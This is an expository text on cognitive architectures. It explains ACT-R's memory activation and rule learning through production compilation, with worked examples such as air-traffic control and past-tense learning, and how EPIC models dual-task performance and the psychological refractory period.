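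The match is in form, not in exact numbers. Anderson and Schooler show that if the odds of needing something follow a power function, recall times should too, but possibly with a different exponent. All three records also consist of language from the 1980s, a narrow sample of what human memory deals with. Still, nobody designed newspapers or e-mail to resemble Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, so the agreement is good evidence that this kind of forgetting is useful.

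The fan effect follows from the same reasoning. If someone mentions a hippie and you know one fact about hippies, you will probably need that fact. If you know three and each is equally likely to matter, the probability of needing any one of them is a third. The logarithm of a third is −ln 3, which is the penalty in the equation.

An experiment Anderson describes supports this interpretation over a simple count of facts. Participants studied two facts about a lawyer equally often, and four facts about a farmer, one of them three times as often as each of the others. That fact made up half of all study of the farmer, as each lawyer fact did for the lawyer. People recognized facts like these about equally fast, although the farmer had twice as many. The formula S − ln(fan) would predict a difference, so it is a shortcut for cases where people have studied all the facts equally.

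Experts can recall facts about their subject quickly, even though knowing so many might be expected to slow them down. Anderson called this the paradox of the expert. For example, people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh. Part of the explanation is that experts use their facts more often. In ACT-R, going from one fact about a topic to ten lowers activation by about 1.15 if the topic has half the attention. Using a fact ten times as often over the same period raises its base level by about 2.3, which more than makes up for the loss.

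### Shifting definitions and free parameters

In *Understanding ACT-R*, Whitehill (2013) found that parts of the theory changed from one publication to the next, often without explanation. The decay rate was a constant in one version, depended on the time between uses in another, and depended in a third on how active the chunk already was when the system used it again. Activation also had two definitions, either the log odds that a chunk matches any rule or the log odds that it matches the rule that fires.

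A good reason to revise the decay rate is that people who study something twice remember it better after a long delay if they spaced the two sessions apart. With a constant decay rate, moving the first session further back can only lower the base level, so the equation always predicts better recall from cramming. The other two versions correct this by making a repetition fade faster if it comes too soon after the last one. But a success for one version does not automatically count for the others, and Anderson and colleagues still used the constant version as the standard one in 2004.

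Whitehill also doubts that activation can be the log odds that a chunk will be needed, as ACT-R's developers describe it. Whether a chunk matches the rule that fires depends on which rules compete, and the activation formula does not include the competing rules. The constant *S* raises a similar problem. If activation is log odds, *S* reflects how unlikely a fact is to be needed when there is no cue. With 26 equally likely sentences, *S* could be as high as ln 26, or about 3.3, but the tutorial's model uses 1.6 because that fits the data. These problems do not affect the predicted times, which do not depend on what activation means. They do weaken the claim that the equations follow from an analysis of the environment, because the analysis explains the equations' general shape but not the values of all their constants.

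The constants raise a further question, which is how much of ACT-R's success comes from adjusting them. The usual values of the decay rate and the noise have stayed much the same across many models. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that *F* and the threshold have varied substantially. In reply, they point to a relationship that they found across models:

F = 0.35 × e^τ

If this relation between *F* and the threshold holds, a modeler who has chosen the threshold can no longer choose *F* freely, and a chunk right at the threshold always takes about 0.35 seconds to recall. *F* only scales the predicted times, so the correlation of 0.986 in the ten-day experiment does not depend on it.

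The second reply is sound for that experiment, but the relationship between *F* and the threshold seems less dependable. It implies that a chunk above the threshold should take less than 0.35 seconds to recall, yet the tutorial's model takes 0.509 seconds to recall that the hippie is in the park. If the relationship applied there, the model would usually fail to recall a sentence that people had learned perfectly.

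Attention weights give ACT-R more freedom to fit data. *Differential fan effect and attentional focus* (Sohn, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) discusses an earlier finding that the number of facts about a location slows people less than the number about an object. The model can produce this difference only with unequal weights. Independent evidence of what people attend to is therefore important, since a flexible model can otherwise fit almost any result.

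It is also unclear which facts to count. Lewis and Anderson's experiment suggests that invented and real facts about Napoleon compete with each other. But Kwok, West and Kelly, in *The fan effect in overlapping data sets and logical inference*, conclude from three experiments that the range of memories that determines the fan is still unresolved. Fisher, Fegley and colleagues, in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, note that the equations work well for fans of one to four, but that little is known about what they predict at realistic sizes. With *S* at 1.6, for example, the strength of a link becomes negative once the fan reaches five. A cue would then make the facts that contain it harder to recall than having no cue. Modelers can avoid this by raising *S*, but people know far more than four facts about familiar people and things.

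### A model of inference from 2026

Some recent work estimates a model's settings from other measurements instead of fitting them to the results it is meant to explain. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, study what people conclude from remarks that seem too obvious to make. If someone says that Mary went to a restaurant and adds "She ate there!", some listeners infer that Mary does not usually eat at restaurants, while others take the remark literally.

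The model tries the literal reading first. Because that reading makes the remark pointless, the model lowers the reading's value and may search for an explanation, such as that Mary normally goes only for a drink, until it finds one or runs out of persistence. Liu and Demberg set each person's persistence from a separate test of reasoning with geometric patterns. They used people's ratings and the probabilities a language model assigns to possible explanations to estimate how easily each story suggests an explanation.

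They tested the model on 1,056 responses from 193 people. It correctly predicted whether a person had drawn the inference in 57.3% of cases, compared with 51.8% for a version with the same settings for everyone and every story. The gain is small and the baseline is weak. People drew the inference in 56.7% of cases, so always predicting that they would is nearly as accurate as the full model. The result suggests that differences in persistence matter, but it leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

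The model also chooses between interpretations by their utilities, the same kind of learned number that ACT-R uses to choose between rules. Its predictions depend little on the activation of stored facts, which is how ACT-R explains the fan effect.

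## How ACT-R turns facts into rules

ACT-R needs a fraction of a second to recall that 3 + 4 = 7. With practice, it can build a rule that contains the answer and skip the recall. The idea comes from an account of skill that Anderson published in 1982, before ACT-R had its present form. In that account, people first learn a skill as a set of facts, which they follow slowly, and later do the task without consulting those facts.

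### From instructions to skill

In 1964 the psychologist Paul Fitts divided skill learning into three stages. At first, learners can only approximate the task and often talk themselves through it. Then they gradually remove their errors and stop talking to themselves. Finally, the skill becomes automatic and keeps getting faster. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) explained these stages as a change in how the mind stores the skill.

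Anderson studied three high school students who were starting geometry proofs. Their textbook showed one worked proof and listed the kinds of reasons that can justify a step: a given fact, a definition, a postulate or a proven theorem. It didn't explain which reason to try first or how to check whether one applied. Even so, all three students had some success with the first exercise right after reading the page.

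To show how this is possible, Anderson wrote 21 general rules. One works through a list of problems in order, and another tries the methods in a list until one succeeds. The textbook's list of reasons is data for these rules, just as 7 + 8 = 15 is data for the rules that add. However, the rules describe an ideal student. They include a correct test of whether a postulate implies a statement, but all three students got this test wrong and needed further teaching.

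Anderson argued that it is safer for new knowledge to enter memory as facts than as rules. Suppose someone tells a gullible child, "If you want something, then you can assume it has happened." A rule like this would mark every goal as achieved, and the child would stop trying to do anything. If the child stores it only as a fact, they can notice that it is false and ignore it.

But following stored facts is slow and puts a heavy load on working memory. When one student first needed the side-angle-side postulate, which gives a condition for two triangles to be congruent, the student went through its wording piece by piece, with long pauses, and had to recheck it. Four problems later, the student suggested the postulate almost at once, without reciting it.

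Anderson attributed this change to knowledge compilation, which combines two processes. Composition merges rules that fire in sequence, and proceduralization writes the facts that rules use into the rules themselves. For example, one rule might dial the first digit of any telephone number and another the next digit. If Mary's number is 432-2815, practice first produces a rule that dials 4 and then 3 when the goal is to call Mary. Eventually a single rule dials all seven digits. This would explain why some people can dial a number that they can no longer recite, since the rule can remain after the fact is forgotten.

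*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) applies this account to skills such as directing one's attention and regulating one's emotions. The thesis uses the account to organize existing findings and proposes a study that could test its predictions.

### Merging two rules

Anderson later gave up knowledge compilation. Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation* (2003), explain that it lacked empirical support and had too many ways to learn faulty rules, some of which sent the system into an endless loop or made it stop too early. Its rules could also keep growing until they took too much computation to match, as some Soar chunks did.

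Niels Taatgen and Anderson replaced it with production compilation, which merges only two rules at a time. Every ACT-R rule can make at most one request to declarative memory, and the merged rule must obey the same limit. Suppose ACT-R has these two rules:

- *Request*: if the goal is to add two numbers, ask declarative memory for their sum.
- *Answer*: if the goal is to add two numbers and their sum is in the retrieval buffer, give that sum as the answer.

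When the numbers are 3 and 4, *Request* fires, the declarative module puts the memory chunk for 3 + 4 = 7 in the buffer, and *Answer* fires. ACT-R then removes the request from the first rule and the condition that tests its result from the second. It replaces the variables with the numbers from this case and merges what is left:

- *Merged*: if the goal is to add 3 and 4, answer 7.

If recall takes 250 milliseconds and each rule takes 50, the time to answer drops from 350 milliseconds to 50. The fact remains in declarative memory, and the two original rules still work for other sums.

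The limit of one request per rule also restricts what ACT-R can learn from longer sequences. Taatgen and Lee describe adding 1, 2 and 3 with three rules. The first requests 1 + 2, the second uses the result to request 3 + 3, and the third answers 6. Merging the first two produces a rule that handles 1, 2 and any third number but still has to request the last sum. Merging that rule with the third produces one that answers 6, but only for 1, 2 and 3. ACT-R can never learn a rule that adds any three numbers in one step, because that rule would need two requests. According to Taatgen and Lee, both Soar and ACT\* could learn such a rule, although people cannot add this way even after long experience.

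ACT-R cannot merge two rules if the first requests something from the eyes or hands and the second depends on the outcome. If one rule asks the visual module to read a word and the next responds to it, a merged rule would contain the word from the earlier occasion. As Anderson and colleagues point out, ACT-R would then hallucinate the word instead of reading it. ACT-R also cannot merge two rules that need the same resource at once, such as the right hand.

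Merged rules are more specific than the rules they come from, but they can still be too general. In a simulated air-traffic task, a DC-10 is allowed to land on the short runway only in some weather. Suppose a model has a general strategy of recalling a similar success and repeating it. If it recalls a DC-10 landing safely on the short runway, compilation can produce a rule that always sends DC-10s there. Taatgen and Lee attribute this mistake to the strategy, because the merged rule does what the two original rules did with that memory.

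### How ACT-R chooses a rule

The merged rule for 3 + 4 does not replace *Request*. Both match when the goal is to add 3 and 4, so ACT-R has to choose between them. It adds random noise to the utility of each matching rule and fires the one with the highest total. The chance of choosing rule *i* is approximately

Pᵢ = e^(Uᵢ/t) / (e^(U₁/t) + e^(U₂/t) + … + e^(Uₙ/t))

where *U* is a rule's utility, *n* is the number of matching rules, and *t* sets the amount of noise. With *t* at 0.5, a rule with a utility of 10 beats a rule with a utility of 9 about 88% of the time. Because of the noise, ACT-R sometimes tries the weaker rule, which lets it find out whether that rule has become the better one.

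Utilities change when a reward arrives. ACT-R then updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward:

U becomes U + a(R − U)

Here *a* is the learning rate, and *R* is the reward minus the time in seconds since the rule fired. If *a* is 0.2 and *R* is 10, a rule's utility rises from 6 to 6.8. If *R* is 0 the next time, it falls to 5.44. The utility is therefore a running average of *R* that gives recent values the most weight.

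Earlier versions, including the one that Anderson and colleagues used in 2004, calculated utility from three quantities:

U = P × G − C

*P* is the estimated probability of reaching the goal if ACT-R uses the rule, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the expected cost in time. *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R* (Rudin and Duek, 2015) describes *G* as the time ACT-R is willing to spend on the goal. Suppose a careful method succeeds 90% of the time and takes 2 seconds, while a quick one succeeds 70% of the time and takes half a second. If the goal is worth 20, *PG* − *C* is 16 for the careful method and 13.5 for the quick one. If the goal is worth only 5, the quick method scores higher, 3 to 2.5.

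Marsha Lovett's model of a stick-building puzzle is an example of this kind of learning. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson describe the experiment in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*. Participants had to make a stick of a given length by adding or subtracting three other sticks, using each as often as they liked. To make 101 from 10, 22 and 155, for example, they could start with 155 and take away 22 twice and 10 once. They saw the sticks but not the numbers, so they had to choose by eye between starting with the long stick and adding up the short ones.

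At first most participants chose whichever stick brought them closer to the target. On problems two through eight, only starting with the long stick worked, and by the seventh problem most participants started with it even when another stick looked closer. For the next three problems only the short sticks worked, and participants switched almost immediately. Lovett's model had four competing rules. Two each used one fixed method, and the other two, which started with slightly higher utilities, chose the method that looked closer. Successes and failures changed these utilities, and the model's choices shifted much as the participants' did. Lovett had to supply the four rules, so the model explains how people switch between strategies but not where the strategies come from.

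### Why a new rule takes over slowly

A newly merged rule has a utility of zero, so its parent, the first of the two rules that produced it, almost always wins. But each time the two original rules fire in sequence, ACT-R builds the same merged rule again. Instead of storing a second copy, it moves the rule's utility toward that of the parent, using the same kind of update with the parent's utility in place of *R*. If the parent has a utility of 10 and the learning rate is 0.2, the new rule goes from 0 to 2, then to 3.6, then to 4.9. With *t* at 0.5 and only these two rules competing, its chances develop as follows:

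| Times ACT-R has re-created the rule | Utility | Chance of beating the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 3 | 4.9 | about 1 in 28,000 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 10% |
| 15 | 9.6 | 33% |
| 20 | 9.9 | 44% |

Repetition alone can raise the new merged rule's utility to its parent's level but no higher. To exceed that level, the new rule has to fire and receive rewards itself. Suppose a reward of 11 normally arrives one second after the parent fires, giving the parent a utility of 10. If the new rule saves 0.4 seconds, its utility settles at 10.4, and ACT-R chooses it over the parent about 69% of the time. If the new rule leads to failures, its utility drops and ACT-R goes back to using the parent.

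ACT-R can then merge the new rule with another one, but only after the new rule has begun to fire. To turn a sequence of eight steps into one rule, ACT-R merges pairs into four rules, then two, then one, and each round has to wait until the rules from the previous round are in use. Rules for rare situations may never be fully merged. Taatgen and Lee suggest that people probably learn the sum of 1, 2 and 3 as a unit, but not the sum of 9, 3 and 4.

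### Learning to direct planes

Modelers often write the rules for a task themselves, which gives them a lot of freedom to fit the data. Production compilation lets a model start with instructions and learn its own rules. Taatgen and Lee tried this on a simplified air-traffic control task. A plane joins a queue about every seven seconds, and the player moves planes into 12 waiting positions on three levels and then lands them on one of four runways. Wind, weather and plane type determine which runways are allowed. Players earn 50 points for a landing and lose 100 if a plane runs out of fuel.

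The model started with no task-specific rules. Its declarative memory contained instructions such as "to land a plane, look at the lowest waiting level", the position of everything on the screen and a reasonably efficient strategy. Its general rules could retrieve the next instruction, move the eyes to a place, press a key or switch to another goal. For example, a chain of three rules retrieves the instruction to look at the lowest level, retrieves that level's location and moves the eyes there. Compilation combines these into one rule, which moves the eyes to the bottom left of the screen when the goal is to land a plane.

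Taatgen and Lee compared the model, with all settings at their standard values, with 65 students over their first ten trials of ten minutes each. The number of planes the model landed in each trial correlated closely with the students' results (r² = 0.97). This mainly shows that the two learning curves have a similar shape, and most models that improve quickly and then level off would score well. The match for individual keystrokes (r² = 0.87) is more informative. The model's slowest keystrokes were also the students' slowest.

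The model landed more planes than the students in the first trials, which Taatgen and Lee attribute to the model starting with too much knowledge. The students still had to find out where things were on the screen and develop a strategy. The model was also much slower than the students at moving planes between levels, because its one fixed strategy made it check for a possible landing first. People used several strategies and sometimes changed them.

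One change of strategy did emerge from practice alone, without new instructions. At first the model fetched a plane, landed it and fetched the next. As it sped up, it fetched planes faster than the runways could take them, so it began to keep a stock of planes ready to land. Human players make the same shift.

### A radar operator with 13 instructions

Anderson and colleagues applied the same method to a simulation of air defense on a warship. The operator picks an unknown aircraft on a radar screen, gathers information about its speed, altitude or radar signal, and enters its identity with a series of function keys. Sixteen people memorized 13 instructions and then worked through 20 six-minute scenarios over two days. Each scenario had 32 identifiable aircraft, and people identified an average of 12.1 in the first scenario and 30.4 in the last.

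The model received the same 13 instructions, rewritten in a restricted format that its general rules could interpret. Anderson and colleagues estimated only two parameters from the data, the threshold for recall and the time needed to understand a label on the screen. They assumed the model could always recall the instructions perfectly and instantly, which people could not quite do.

The last step of each identification, pressing F1 to save the record, shows what the model learned. At first, this step took 1.738 seconds after the previous keystroke. The model retrieved the instruction to select "save" and tried to retrieve its location on the menu. When this failed after 368 milliseconds, the model retrieved how to search the menu, looked at the lower left, read the label there and pressed the key. By the end of practice, merged rules requested F1 directly and the step took 0.300 seconds,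 the time a finger needs to return, start the next press and strike the key. No further learning of rules could shorten it.

The model improved by merging rules and by storing the positions of menu items as memory chunks, which became easier to recall with use. Anderson and colleagues ran the simulation with each kind of learning turned off and found that both contributed substantially. The model's times followed the participants' reasonably closely on all five parts of the task.

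The model also looked at the various parts of the screen in roughly the same proportions as people did, but this comparison covers only some of people's eye movements. About half went to places with no useful information or off the screen, where the model never looked. The modelers also had freedom in how the instructions were rewritten. The rewritten version breaks the task down into goals that Anderson and colleagues assumed people already knew how to achieve, and another breakdown might have led to different times.

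### Why children say "breaked"

Children often use the correct past tense of an irregular verb, such as "broke", before they start to say "breaked". Later they return to "broke", even though their parents seldom correct their grammar. *Why do children say "breaked"?* gives the usual explanation, that children remember irregular forms individually and add "-ed" when they cannot recall one. Adults do the same with rare verbs, such as when they say "strived" instead of "strove". This explains the errors, but not how children learn the rule or why memory takes precedence over it.

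Taatgen and Anderson (2002), in *Why do children learn to say “Broke”?*, tried to answer both questions with an ACT-R model. The model had three strategies that are not specific to grammar. It could recall a verb's past tense, copy the pattern of another verb it remembered, or leave the verb unchanged. It had no rule for adding "-ed" and no stored past tenses. Its vocabulary was 478 verbs that children or their parents use. Of these, 389 are regular, but the 89 irregular verbs are so common that regular verbs account for only about a quarter of use.

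The model learns the "-ed" rule by copying an example. If it needs the past tense of "smash" and happens to recall "worked", one rule copies the ending from "worked". A second rule applies because "worked" keeps its stem unchanged, and it leaves the stem of "smash" unchanged too. When ACT-R merges the two rules, the recalled ending becomes part of the new rule, which adds "-ed" to any verb. A single regular example is enough, so regular verbs do not need to be in the majority. The model takes about a month of simulated experience to learn its first new rule, and longer to learn this one, because it seldom copies and usually recalls an irregular verb when it does.

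The new rule then competes with the other strategies. In this early version of production compilation, a new rule's utility started somewhat below its parent's, with extra noise that faded over time, instead of starting at zero. The "-ed" rule soon overtook both copying and the strategy of leaving the verb unchanged. The model also learned a rule that adds no ending, based on irregular examples, but this rule never gained enough utility to survive once the extra noise had faded.

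The model produces "breaked" when it fails to recall "broke" and applies the "-ed" rule instead. Before it learned the rule, the same failure usually produced "break", which looks like a missing past tense rather than a wrong one. As the model encounters "broke" more often, the activation of the correct form rises and the errors fade without anyone correcting them. The model also stores its own mistakes, so it could in principle recall "breaked" later, but the correct forms are usually more active.

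The model favors recall over the "-ed" rule because Taatgen and Anderson gave regular forms a penalty, on the grounds that adding an ending makes a word longer and may require adjusting its sound. The penalty is plausible, but the model depends on it to explain why recall is favored, which earlier accounts had simply assumed. If the penalty were much lower, the rule could displace recall for common irregular verbs too.

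Taatgen and Anderson compared their model with neural networks that other researchers had trained on the same problem. Those networks learned by comparing their output with the correct answer, and one well-known network hardly generalized when regular verbs made up less than half of the training items. The ACT-R model needed neither correction nor a majority of regular verbs. But it represents a verb only as a stem and an ending, without its sounds, so it cannot learn that "sing" and "ring" change in the same way. In *Constraints on Generalization* (2003), Taatgen and Dijkstra extended the model to cover the rarer mistake of applying an irregular pattern to a verb that doesn't follow it.

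### Compared with chunking in Soar

A Soar chunk summarizes a whole substate, however many rules fired in it. ACT-R learns as it performs a task normally, from whichever two rules have just fired. It doesn't need an impasse, so it can speed up behavior that was already successful but slow.

Soar's method also produces more general rules than ACT-R's. Soar's learned subtraction rule can cover many digits because it looks up several facts in one step. An ACT-R rule can request only one fact, so it has to contain the others and works only for particular numbers. This makes ACT-R's rules quick to match and closer to what people seem able to do in one step, but ACT-R needs many more rules to cover the same problems.

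A Soar chunk can fire as soon as it exists, so an overgeneral one can cause an error the next time it matches. ACT-R introduces new rules slowly, which gives some protection, since a faulty rule must first be re-created many times and then loses utility if it leads to failure. A faulty rule can still keep a high utility if its failures are rare or never affect the reward.

ACT-R's gradual learning matches human learning better than Soar's immediate learning does. Laird reports that Stearns (2021) had to give Soar a similar delay to model human skill learning closely. For an AI agent, immediate learning is usually an advantage, because a robot that has worked out a correct plan can reuse it without first working it out many more times.

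## How EPIC does two tasks at once

EPIC fires every matching rule in each cycle, whichever task the rule belongs to, so its cognitive processor can work on two tasks at once. People, however, usually slow down when they combine tasks. Meyer and Kieras traced the slowing to the eyes, hands and voice, which can each do only one thing at a time, and to the strategies people use for sharing them between tasks.

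### The delayed second response

Much of the evidence comes from an experiment that psychologists have run in many versions for half a century. In a typical version, a person hears a tone and presses a left-hand key to show whether it is high or low. A digit also appears on a screen, and the person presses a right-hand key that depends on the digit. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the digit, usually from zero to about a second. The person is asked to respond quickly to both, but to the tone first.

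People take about equally long to respond to the tone whatever the gap between the tone and the digit. They respond to the digit in the normal time when the gap is long, but can take hundreds of milliseconds longer when it is short. This delay is the psychological refractory period effect. At the shortest gaps, showing the digit one millisecond earlier slows the response to it by about one millisecond, as if work on the digit had to wait for some part of the work on the tone.

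Only part of the work has to wait, though. When there is no gap between the tone and the digit, people usually answer the digit sooner than they would if they finished the tone task before starting on the digit. In the account Pashler (1994) describes, people can perceive the digit while still dealing with the tone, and can carry out one movement while thinking about another. But they can choose only one response at a time, so choosing a response is a bottleneck.

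Under the bottleneck account, choosing a key for the digit has to wait its turn and then run in full, so making that choice harder should add the same amount of time at every gap between the two signals. In an experiment that Hawkins, Rodriguez and Reicher published in 1979, participants sorted either two or eight different digits onto two keys, and eight digits took longer. When the first signal was a tone, the extra time was much smaller at short gaps than at long ones, contrary to the prediction.

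### A rule processor with eyes, ears and hands

The processors for EPIC's rules, senses and muscles all run at the same time. Kieras and Meyer took most of the timings from earlier experiments and keep them the same in every model:

| Processor | What it does | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | registers that an object has appeared, then its shape, then what it is | 50, 100 and about 250 ms after it appears |
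| Auditory | registers that a tone has begun, then its pitch | 50 and about 250 ms after it begins |
| Cognitive | matches all rules and fires every one that matches | 50 ms per cycle |
| Manual | prepares the features of a movement, such as which hand and finger, then starts it | 50 ms per feature, 50 ms to start |
| Ocular | prepares and makes eye movements | 50 ms per feature, 50 ms to start, then 4 ms per degree |

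The peripheral processors have strict limits. EPIC can read text only within one degree of its point of gaze, and at the edge of its vision it registers little more than where objects are and whether one has just appeared. Both hands share a single manual processor, which can prepare only one movement at a time, although it can prepare the next movement while carrying out the current one.

EPIC's cognitive processor has no limit on how many rules can fire at once, and a cycle takes equally long whether one rule fires or twenty. Meyer and Kieras (1997) defend this assumption mainly on methodological grounds in *Précis to A Practical Unified Theory of Cognition and Action*. They argue that any interference between two tasks can be attributed to competition for a general mental capacity, so an architecture that includes one can explain interference too easily. They preferred to start from limits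 that obviously exist, such as that eyes cannot point in two directions at once, and see how much those could explain.

### Postponing the second response

If EPIC ran both tasks as fast as it could, it would sometimes answer the digit before the tone and break the experimenter's instructions. Meyer and Kieras therefore proposed that people deliberately hold the second response back. In EPIC, this is the job of executive rules, which coordinate the rules for the separate tasks. Simplified, the rules for the experiment are:

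- *Start* (executive): if the warning signal appears, make both tasks current goals and mark the digit task "deferred".
- *Answer tone*: if the tone is high, send "press with the left index finger" to the manual processor.
- *Choose key*: if the digit is 3 and the digit task is deferred, note "right index finger" in working memory.
- *Release* (executive): if the left hand has started to move, change the mark on the digit task to "immediate".
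- *Send key*: if the digit task is immediate and working memory contains a noted finger, send that finger's movement to the manual processor.

Executive rules are ordinary production rules. They control other rules only by changing what is in working memory. For example, they can suspend a task by deleting its goal. EPIC therefore needs no special supervising mechanism, and learning to coordinate two tasks means learning another skill.

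Suppose, in round numbers, that EPIC needs 250 milliseconds to recognize a tone or a digit and 160 to press a key once it has the command, and that choosing a key takes one cycle for an easy digit and three for a hard one. The tone sounds at time 0. *Answer tone* fires between 250 and 300 milliseconds, the left hand starts to move at 450, and its key goes down at 460. *Release* takes one further cycle, so the digit task is free from 500 onward.

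| Milliseconds after the tone | Gap of 50, easy digit | Gap of 50, hard digit | Gap of 800, easy digit | Gap of 800, hard digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit appears | 50 | 50 | 800 | 800 |
| EPIC recognizes the digit | 300 | 300 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| EPIC has chosen the key | 350 | 450 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Manual processor receives the command | 550 | 550 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Key goes down | 710 | 710 | 1,260 | 1,360 |
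| **Response time for the digit** | **660** | **660** | **460** | **560** |

At the short gap, EPIC chooses the key for either digit before the digit task is free to respond, so the hard digit's extra 100 milliseconds of choosing don't delay the response. At the long gap, the tone task is over before the digit appears. The rules can then choose a key and send the command in the same cycle, and the hard digit takes 100 milliseconds longer than the easy one. If *Choose key* also had to wait for *Release*, the hard digit would take 760 milliseconds at the short gap, and the 100-millisecond difference would appear at both gaps.

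Kieras and Meyer (1994), in *The EPIC Architecture for Modeling Human Information-Processing and Performance*, compared these two possibilities with the 1979 data. The model that postponed the choice overestimated the effect of difficulty at short gaps, while the model that postponed only the response fitted closely. EPIC accounted for about 99% of the variation in average response times for the second task across all four combinations of signals and responses in the experiment, but Kieras and Meyer used a different executive strategy for each combination to achieve this fit.

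When both signals were visual, they were more than five degrees apart, so people had to move their eyes from one to the other. By the time EPIC recognizes the second signal, it has already chosen its response to the first. The two choices therefore don't overlap, and making the second one harder adds about the same time whatever the gap between the signals. The data showed the same pattern. Eye movements alone can produce it, though it looks like a bottleneck in choosing responses.

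### Cautious and daring strategies

The executive rules can hold the second task back before EPIC recognizes its signal, before it chooses a response or before it moves. They can release the task once EPIC has recognized the first task's signal, chosen the first response or made that response. Meyer and Kieras call a strategy cautious if it allows little overlap between the tasks and daring if it allows a lot. They expected people to differ in which strategies they used.

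An experiment by Erick Lauber and colleagues, with a harder tone task, supported this. On average, the eight participants showed about the same effect of difficulty at every gap, as the bottleneck account predicts, but only one of them showed that pattern individually. The effect shrank at short gaps for four participants and grew for three. Newell told psychologists never to average over methods because the average can misrepresent individuals in this way.

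Lauber and colleagues then gave eight new people three days of training in which both tasks had equal priority and the answers could come in any order. When they returned to the standard instructions, all eight showed a smaller effect of difficulty at short gaps. This is good evidence that how people schedule two tasks depends partly on training. It also shows how flexible the theory is, since it can explain an effect that grows at short gaps with cautious strategies and one that shrinks with daring strategies.

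### Telephone operators and pilots

Meyer and Kieras applied the same ideas to practical work. In one project they modeled telephone operators, who listen to a customer, type a billing number and check the screen. In another they modeled a cockpit simulation that Ballas, Heitmeyer and Perez had run at the Naval Research Laboratory. Participants kept a cursor on a moving target with the right hand and, in a separate window, classified aircraft and missile sites as hostile or neutral with the left. For each job, Meyer and Kieras compared a model that finished one response before preparing the next with a model that overlapped them:

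| Task | Strategy | Variation explained (R²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's keystrokes in one call | one step at a time | 4% | 1,150 ms |
| Operator's keystrokes in one call | overlapping | 93% | 95 ms |
| Classifying objects in the cockpit | one step at a time | 87% | 439 ms |
| Classifying objects in the cockpit | overlapping | 98% | 90 ms |

The step-by-step model of the cockpit task matched the general pattern of the results, explaining 87% of the variation, but it was far too slow, which shows why one measure of fit is not enough. Meyer and Kieras concluded that people could not have worked so fast with a bottleneck in choosing responses. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the slow model also kept the eyes from moving to the next object until the hand had responded to the current one. A system that fires one rule at a time could still overlap eye and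 hand movements.

In a simpler task that isolates the role of the eyes, people kept a cursor on a target while watching for an arrow that showed which of two buttons to press. The distance between target and arrow varied. Kieras and Meyer, in *Predicting Human Performance in Dual-Task Tracking and Decision Making with Computational Models*, first tried a model that stopped tracking whenever an arrow appeared and resumed after the button press. It matched people's response times to the arrow but lost the target far more than they did, even with the fastest plausible timings. A second model moved its eyes to the arrow and started moving them back at once, while the visual processor was still working out which way the arrow pointed. It tracked in the spare moments and matched both the response times and the tracking data.

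At times in the cockpit study, the computer took over classifying the objects, and people were slow at first when they took the job back. In an early model, Kieras and Meyer assumed that people had ignored the display in the meantime and so didn't know which object had been waiting longest. The model therefore picked objects at random, which slowed it by about 500 milliseconds per response, compared with about 800 for people. If this explanation is right, a display could help by making the most urgent object blink.

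### Rules without learning

EPIC cannot learn rules, so someone has to write every rule in a model, including the executive ones. Meyer and Kieras left open the possibility of adding learning later, but in 1995 Kieras and Meyer described EPIC's purpose as representing the limits on people's ability to perform tasks. The theory covers which procedures human eyes and hands permit and how fast a person can carry them out, but not how the person learns them.

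An EPIC model can reflect practice only if the modeler replaces one set of rules with another. In 1994 Kieras and Meyer suggested that a beginner's rules would follow the goals of the task one by one. After extreme practice, they suggested, the rules would interleave steps from different goals, for example by starting an eye movement early to get information for a later step. EPIC can run both sets and predict how much time the expert would save, which is useful to someone designing a workstation. But EPIC can't turn the first set into the second or predict how long the change should take.

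### Two tasks with almost no delay

If people can choose two responses at once, the delay should disappear when nothing forces them to hold one back. Meyer and Kieras listed five conditions for this: the tasks have equal priority, people try to do both quickly, the responses can come in any order, the tasks use different senses and muscles, and people have practiced enough to have complete rules for each task.

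Eric Schumacher, working with Meyer and Kieras, set up such a case. Participants heard one of three tones and said "one", "two" or "three". At the same moment a circle appeared in one of three positions, and they pressed the matching key with the right hand. By the fifth session, they did the two tasks together almost as fast as separately. The average times, in milliseconds, from the 1997 report of this work were:

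| Task | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Say the number for the tone | 445 | 456 |
| Press the key for the position | 279 | 283 |

When the same people then did the tasks under the usual instructions, with the tone first, the delay in the second response came back. This is hard to explain if the delay comes entirely from a fixed limit, and it supports the view that the instructions produce much of it. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) later published three experiments in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* and concluded that at least some participants achieve such time sharing after a modest amount of practice.

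### The same results with one rule at a time

Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, showed that an architecture can produce these results while firing only one rule at a time. They gave ACT-R hand and speech modules modeled on EPIC's, and these modules run in parallel with each other and with the rules.

In the refractory-period experiment, the rule processor is idle while the hand prepares its response to the tone. ACT-R can use that time to choose the key for the digit and then hold back the response, as EPIC does. The worked timeline above needs no parallel rules, because *Answer tone* finishes at 300 milliseconds, just as the work on the digit begins, and *Release* fires only after the key has been chosen. The wait hides the difficulty of the digit in both architectures.

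Byrne and Anderson tested this on two more experiments by Schumacher and colleagues. In one, the hard version of the second task took 150 milliseconds longer than the easy version at the longest gap but only 100 milliseconds longer at the shortest. In the other, where people answered the tone aloud, the difference fell from 90 milliseconds to 40. Byrne and Anderson fitted their model's free parameters using only the longest gaps, and the model then predicted the results at the shorter gaps well (R² of 0.98 and 0.91).

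A model that fires only one rule at a time can also produce near-perfect time sharing. In the ACT-R model, the circle's position is quick to perceive, so the rule that chooses a key fires while the hearing module is still working on the tone. By the time the hearing module finishes, the hand is preparing its movement and the rule processor is free again. The model had one value fitted to the data, the 50 milliseconds for recognizing the tone. The same step took 95 milliseconds in the refractory-period models, though the tones there were much closer in pitch.

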